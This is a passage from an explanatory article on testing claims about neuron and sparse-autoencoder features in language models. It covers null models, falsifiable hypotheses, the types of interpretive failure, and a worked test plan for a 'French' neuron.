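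Other papers from 2026 look for measures that do separate learned features from random ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also found high label scores for a random GPT-2, but the features didn't reappear when the autoencoder was retrained from a different starting point, so it suggests checking reproducibility as well. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* compared trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to human annotations fell sharply for both controls, but one measure of overall similarity rated the untrained autoencoder above the trained ones. The failure that Heap and colleagues found is thus a weakness of particular scores, and new scores can be tested for it before use.

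### Choosing a null model

A null model is useful only if it removes the thing that a claim is about and keeps everything else. The common ones differ in what they keep:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a higher real score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | The neuron and the property are related in this dataset |
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the inputs | Training contributed to the relationship |
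| Random layers, trained embeddings | What the model learned about individual tokens | Training of the later layers contributed |
| Random directions or rotated activations | All the information in the layer | The neuron matches the property better than an arbitrary mixture of neurons does |
| Early checkpoint | What the model had learned by then | Later training contributed |

The four random neurons that detect French would outperform a baseline with shuffled labels but not one with random weights. Rotated activations suit claims about single neurons, but they can't test an ordinary linear probe on a whole layer, because the probe can undo the rotation and get the same score. For the BERT neurons with a different label in each dataset, the useful comparison was with random directions, which produced patterns just as often.

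The choice of null model can also change the result. Heap and colleagues randomised weights in two main ways. They either used the model's weights from before training or drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The second method gave results closer to the trained model's, so it was the stricter null. A researcher who compares a network only with its untrained version may mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of what the weights have learned.

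### Learned or used

If a neuron detects a property better than the neurons in a network with random weights do, that is evidence that training strengthened the relationship between the neuron and the property. The relationship may still be a by-product that no later layer uses. Failing to beat the random network also doesn't show that the model doesn't use the neuron. For example, a trained model could rely heavily on a neuron that detects "de", even though a random network has neurons that detect it just as well.

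Only interventions can show whether the model uses an encoded property, and they need null models too. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether swapping features between "Paris" and "Tokyo" could make the model place Paris in Japan while leaving other facts, such as the language spoken there, unchanged. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74, and autoencoders whose feature directions were random and fixed scored 0.57 to 0.62. Most of the score therefore didn't require learned directions, and only the difference of 0.10 to 0.17 is evidence for them.

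## How can a claim about a neuron be made falsifiable?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible result would show that it is wrong. "This neuron has something to do with French" is barely falsifiable, because almost any result is compatible with it. A rate of 50% would refute a more specific claim, such as "This neuron is active on at least 70% of French passages." Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that research on single neurons relied too much on untested intuitions.

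They accept intuition as a source of ideas, but warn that it works badly in high dimensions. For example, most draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution lie near the middle, but in thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them lie in a thin shell at about the same distance from the centre.

According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures and examples of what activates a neuron encourage people to assume that they represent the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the task, and that it is typical of the network. Each assumption can be false. For example, a method that generates a neuron's "optimal" input may produce a plain grey square even though the neuron responds most to images of random noise. When researchers removed a well-known "sentiment neuron" from a language model, the model could still classify sentiment almost as well.

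### From a vague hypothesis to a strong one

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis in stages:

| Strength | Hypothesis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network will contain selective neurons | Some would exist by chance, and they may do nothing |
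| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy | It doesn't predict how much, or on which inputs |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons, removing a "curve" direction will do more damage | See below |

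The strong version predicts on which inputs performance will drop and includes a competing explanation, but it has two problems. First, ablation can't show whether selectivity is "necessary", as Leavitt and Morcos acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. Second, the comparison between neurons and directions is uneven. Every neuron is itself a direction, so an unrestricted search over directions should find one at least as selective as the best neuron. Removing that direction could reduce performance more than removing the neuron, even if the network mostly relied on single neurons.

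### Four ways for a claim to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four failures that people often lump together:

| Failure | What happens | Example for a French neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Other data, random seeds or settings would give a different result | The neuron scores well on 50 passages by luck |
| Poor fit | Even the best available explanation describes the network badly | "French" beats every other label with an F1 of 0.2 |
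| Non-uniqueness | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Every French passage in the test has accented letters |
| Mismatch | The measurement doesn't address the claim | A researcher cites probing accuracy as proof that the model uses the neuron |

Collecting more data of the same kind helps only with estimation error. The paper describes the other problems in terms of an explanation's average error over a set of questions about the network:

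$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\left[ D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big) \right]$$

Here $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up. For a label, the question could be whether the neuron is active on a given passage. If $D$ is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, $L$ is the share of passages on which the label is wrong. The fit is poor if even the best label has a high $L$, and the best label isn't unique if several tie for the lowest $L$.

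The paper asks researchers to report six things:

1. The behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the explanations they considered, and their measure of error.
2. The error that remains for the best explanation.
3. Whether the evidence supports one explanation or several. If several, they should report them all.
4. How much the result varies across seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
5. How it compares with null models.
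6. Whether the claim is descriptive, predictive or causal, and which alternatives remain open.

### When several labels fit every test

Suppose a researcher has tested a neuron on the first four of these sentences:

| Sentence | French? | Accented letters? | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les élèves étudient à l'école | Yes | Yes | Active |
| Le café est fermé | Yes | Yes | Active |
| The shop is closed | No | No | Not active |
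| De winkel is dicht (Dutch) | No | No | Not active |
| Le chat dort sur le lit | Yes | No | Not tested |
| El niño comió después (Spanish) | No | Yes | Not tested |

The labels "French", "accented letters", "French or accented" and "French with accents" all fit the four results. They differ only in what they predict for two untested kinds of sentence: French without accents, and other languages with accents. Each kind has two possible outcomes, and each of the four combinations matches one label. Testing a few sentences of each kind could therefore separate the labels, while adding more sentences like the first four would not.

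Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, illustrate why the choice of label matters by imagining a translation model whose training data contains no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that makes this model choose the masculine Spanish article "el" could respond to doctors or to men. The model is biased if the neuron responds to doctors, because it is then inferring gender from a profession, but if the neuron responds to men, the model is just following the grammar.

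Causal claims can have the same problem. The dead-salmons paper describes a tiny network in which two neurons, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we set B to 0, A alone still gives the right output, and vice versa. The explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" therefore fit equally well. Simplicity can't decide between the first two, because A and B are interchangeable. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which rules out "B does it", and the same test on B rules out "A does it". In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the explanations.

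### Labels that are too vague to test

A label can also pass every test because nobody has settled what it means. The pizza label from the audit of GPT-4's work is not unusual, since Huang and colleagues report that more than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". Another common form is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could mean all sentence endings or only full stops. Suppose a test has 800 full stops and 200 question marks, and the neuron is active on every full stop and no question marks. The label's sensitivity is 1.0 if it means full stops and 0.8 if it means all sentence endings, so anyone who chooses the meaning after seeing the activations can pick the one that scores higher.

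Huang and colleagues suggest that labels may be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language, because a program gives a definite answer for every input. They did this for labels about spelling, using text-matching patterns to check them. But it is hard to write a short program that recognises sarcasm, or even French.

Ordinary language can still be testable if researchers write down a rule for applying it and keep to that rule. Huang and colleagues' audit in effect supports this. To test "years between 2000 and 2003", the researchers decided that "between" includes both ends, which let them list the four years. A written rule will still leave borderline cases, so two people can apply it independently and report how often they agree. Dropping the cases on which they disagree, as the audit did with ambiguous sentences, limits the result to clear examples.

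### Testing "this neuron detects French text"

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in a Pythia model that is active almost only on French text, but they considered it extremely difficult to prove that the neuron responds to French alone, partly because the proof requires a definition of French. The neuron was also active on French names in text that wasn't French.

A plan for testing such a neuron might look like this. All the numbers in the plan are illustrative.

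1. Write the labelling rule. A 50-token passage is French if at least 45 tokens belong to French sentences, and not French if at most 5 do. The test omits passages in between. French names in an English sentence count as English.
2. State the population, such as ordinary web text, of which 1% is French.
3. Fix the threshold. Using the parliamentary speeches in which they found the neuron, the researchers choose the average activation that best separates French from other text, say 1.5. They don't change it afterwards.
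4. Set minimum scores: a sensitivity of 0.70, and a positive predictive value of 0.80 on web text.
5. Choose held-out corpora, such as novels, film subtitles and online forums, that played no part in finding the neuron.
6. Choose a null model. The researchers repeat the search in 20 copies of the model with random weights, enough for a p-value just below 0.05.

The minimum positive predictive value is stricter than it looks. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a base rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate can be at most

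$$f = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01 \times (1 - 0.80)}{0.80 \times 0.99} = 0.002$$

The French neuron in the earlier table had a false-alarm rate of 0.012 and would fail. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.002, researchers would need about 1,500 non-French passages with no false alarms.

They also need a rule for close results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) decided each prediction by where its confidence interval fell relative to a threshold fixed in advance. With 200 French passages and a minimum sensitivity of 0.70, the rule would work like this:

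| Active passages | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (80%) | 0.74 to 0.85 | Supported |
| 144 (72%) | 0.65 to 0.78 | Undecided |
| 120 (60%) | 0.53 to 0.67 | Refuted |

The most informative part of the plan is the choice of other texts. Gurnee and colleagues explain the difficulty with the property "is a politician". If a dataset contains only people's names, a neuron for politics in general will look like a neuron for politicians. If it contains politicians' names and random words, a neuron for people will. A dataset of French and English has the same weakness, so the test needs groups on which the rival labels disagree:

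| Passages | French | Accented letters | Romance language | Not English | Connected with France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French with accents | Active | Active | Active | Active | Active |
| French without accents | Active | – | Active | Active | Active |
| Spanish with accents | – | Active | Active | Active | – |
| Czech with accents | – | Active | – | Active | – |
| Dutch without accents | – | – | – | Active | – |
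| English | – | – | – | – | – |
| English with French names | – | – | – | – | Active |

Each column gives one label's predictions, and no two columns are the same. The researchers could use 200 passages per row and require the neuron to be active on at least 70% of the passages in rows where the label predicts activity, and on at most 10% in the other rows. Translations of the same passages would keep the topic constant. The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found might fit "connected with France" better than "French" on the last row.

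A claim that a model uses a neuron should predict what happens when the neuron is changed. Gurnee and colleagues set one French neuron to zero in each of two models. The average prediction error on French text rose by 8% in a model with about 12,000 neurons, and by only 0.2% in one with about 524,000. Two neurons aren't enough to show that the effect shrinks in proportion to the number of neurons, but they suggest that a fixed minimum, such as 1%, would be too strict for large models. The test plan could instead require the error to rise at least five times as much on French as on Spanish or English, and more than it does when 95 of 100 neurons with similar activations are each set to zero separately.

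*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that even a component that is important, decodable and reversible under ablation needs matched interventional tests before anyone assigns it a meaning. To test whether the neuron encodes French, the researchers could take a French passage and its English translation, end both with words spelled alike in the two languages, such as "table, restaurant, village", and copy the neuron's activation on these words from the French version into the English one. They would predict that French words become at least twice as likely to come next, and that Spanish words don't.

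The plan gives each version of the claim its own way to fail:

| Version of the claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| The neuron responds to French | Its sensitivity is clearly below 0.70 |
| Its activity indicates French in web text | Its positive predictive value is clearly below 0.80 |
| It responds to French rather than to a rival property | Its activity on any row of the rival table clearly contradicts the "French" column |
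| The label holds beyond parliamentary speeches | The neuron fails in novels, subtitles or forums |
| Training produced the detector | The random copies contain equally good detectors |
| The model uses this neuron to continue in French | Ablation harms French no more than other languages, and copying the activation has no effect |

If a neuron said to detect French fails only on subtitles, the researchers can propose that it detects formal French, but they need new data to test this. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a reason to set numerical minimums in advance: a claim that misses one has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

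A neuron that passes every test could still respond to something too rare to appear in the samples. To check for this, Gurnee and colleagues suggest reading the neuron's top-activating examples in kinds of text that should contain little French.

### Is the label wrong, or the unit?

Suppose the neuron responds to French in every corpus, but ablating it changes nothing. Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Position* that this can happen because the property is spread over many neurons. The result is evidence against the claim that the model depends on this neuron, but not against the claim that the model uses information about French somewhere in the same layer.

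Repeating the intervention on larger groups of neurons helps separate these possibilities. If ablating the 50 best French neurons harms performance on French much more than on other languages, the mistake was to expect one neuron to matter alone. If the neuron is often inactive on French text, "French" is the wrong label for it, regardless of how the rest of the layer behaves.

Huang and colleagues suspect that neurons are the wrong unit, since they found no task in which changing one neuron had the predicted effect. But they also found that GPT-4's labels were little help in choosing larger groups of neurons. They trained probes to predict from the activations whether text fitted a label. With one neuron that had the label, the average F1 was 0.60, against 0.29 for a random neuron. With 16 neurons whose labels were similar, it was 0.73, against 0.69 for 16 random neurons.

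Arora and colleagues present evidence that small sets of neurons can explain a model's behaviour, which suggests that single neurons are a sensible unit of analysis. In a language task, they label some neurons "French connectors or conjunctions" and others "French tokens indicating possession". A search for one French neuron could fail in a network that divides French in this way, even if single neurons are a sensible unit.

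Researchers should decide before the test which results would count against the label and which would count against treating a single neuron as the unit of analysis. Otherwise they can explain away any failed intervention by saying that the property must be distributed across many neurons.

### Standards proposed in 2026

Lin and Liu want papers to state whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, and list its assumptions. They also want papers to test at least one of these assumptions or say what would count against it, and to explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail. One assumption behind ablating a neuron is that the relevant information is concentrated in that neuron.

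They examined ten papers and found that none had a section dedicated to such assumptions or fully tested any of them, though three included a partial check. They also report that none of a larger set of 30 papers had such a section, but this adds little because the coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't show a section in the main text. The case for stating assumptions doesn't depend on these counts.

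*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for them. It distinguishes evidence of association, evidence about the effects of interventions, and claims about what would have happened on a particular input. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence, but that figure depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues treat "encodes" as potentially a strong causal claim, while researchers who follow Antverg and Belinkov mean only that the information can be read from the activations. Defining the word would close some of these gaps without new experiments.

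Other proposals concern how the field checks its results. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a public platform for replications, negative results and criticism that don't fit into papers. It also recommends treating guidelines as minimum requirements, because a study that passes a checklist can still be wrong. Barez and colleagues say that the field still lacks a standard evaluation, and propose evaluating methods on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity.

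Some researchers already preregister their studies, which means they fix their predictions and analysis before seeing the data. The study that used confidence intervals to judge its predictions was preregistered, and its result was the opposite of what it was meant to show. Preregistration makes it harder to adjust an analysis until it gives the desired answer, but it doesn't fix a bad design. A preregistered comparison of accented French with English would still not show whether the neuron responds to French or to accents.

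### How much testing does a label need?

What would falsify a claim about a neuron depends partly on the claim's purpose. Realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm and that research should find it. For them, the label "French" is correct only if detecting French is the neuron's role in that algorithm. Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps with a task. If a company uses the neuron to send French documents to French-speaking staff, it may not matter whether the neuron responds to French or to accented letters.

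It would matter once customers began sending messages without accents. Joshi and colleagues make this objection to the pragmatic position, arguing that success on a test task supports wider use only if the test rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. The dead-salmons paper, which favours the pragmatic view, argues that realists need unique explanations too, since they can't claim to have found the one algorithm while several fit the evidence. The two sides can therefore use the same tests and differ mainly on when to stop. A pragmatist can stop once the remaining labels agree on every likely input, while a realist has to keep trying to separate them.

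Exploratory work needs a different standard. The dead-salmons paper exempts such work from its framework because the purpose of exploration is to produce hypotheses. Requiring the full French plan for each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would make a catalogue of labels impossible, and even rough labels can help a researcher decide which neurons to examine. Problems begin when someone treats one of these labels as a finding. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) combines labelling with testing. It selects inputs that consistently activate a neuron, proposes a label from them, and then tests the label by intervening on the neuron.
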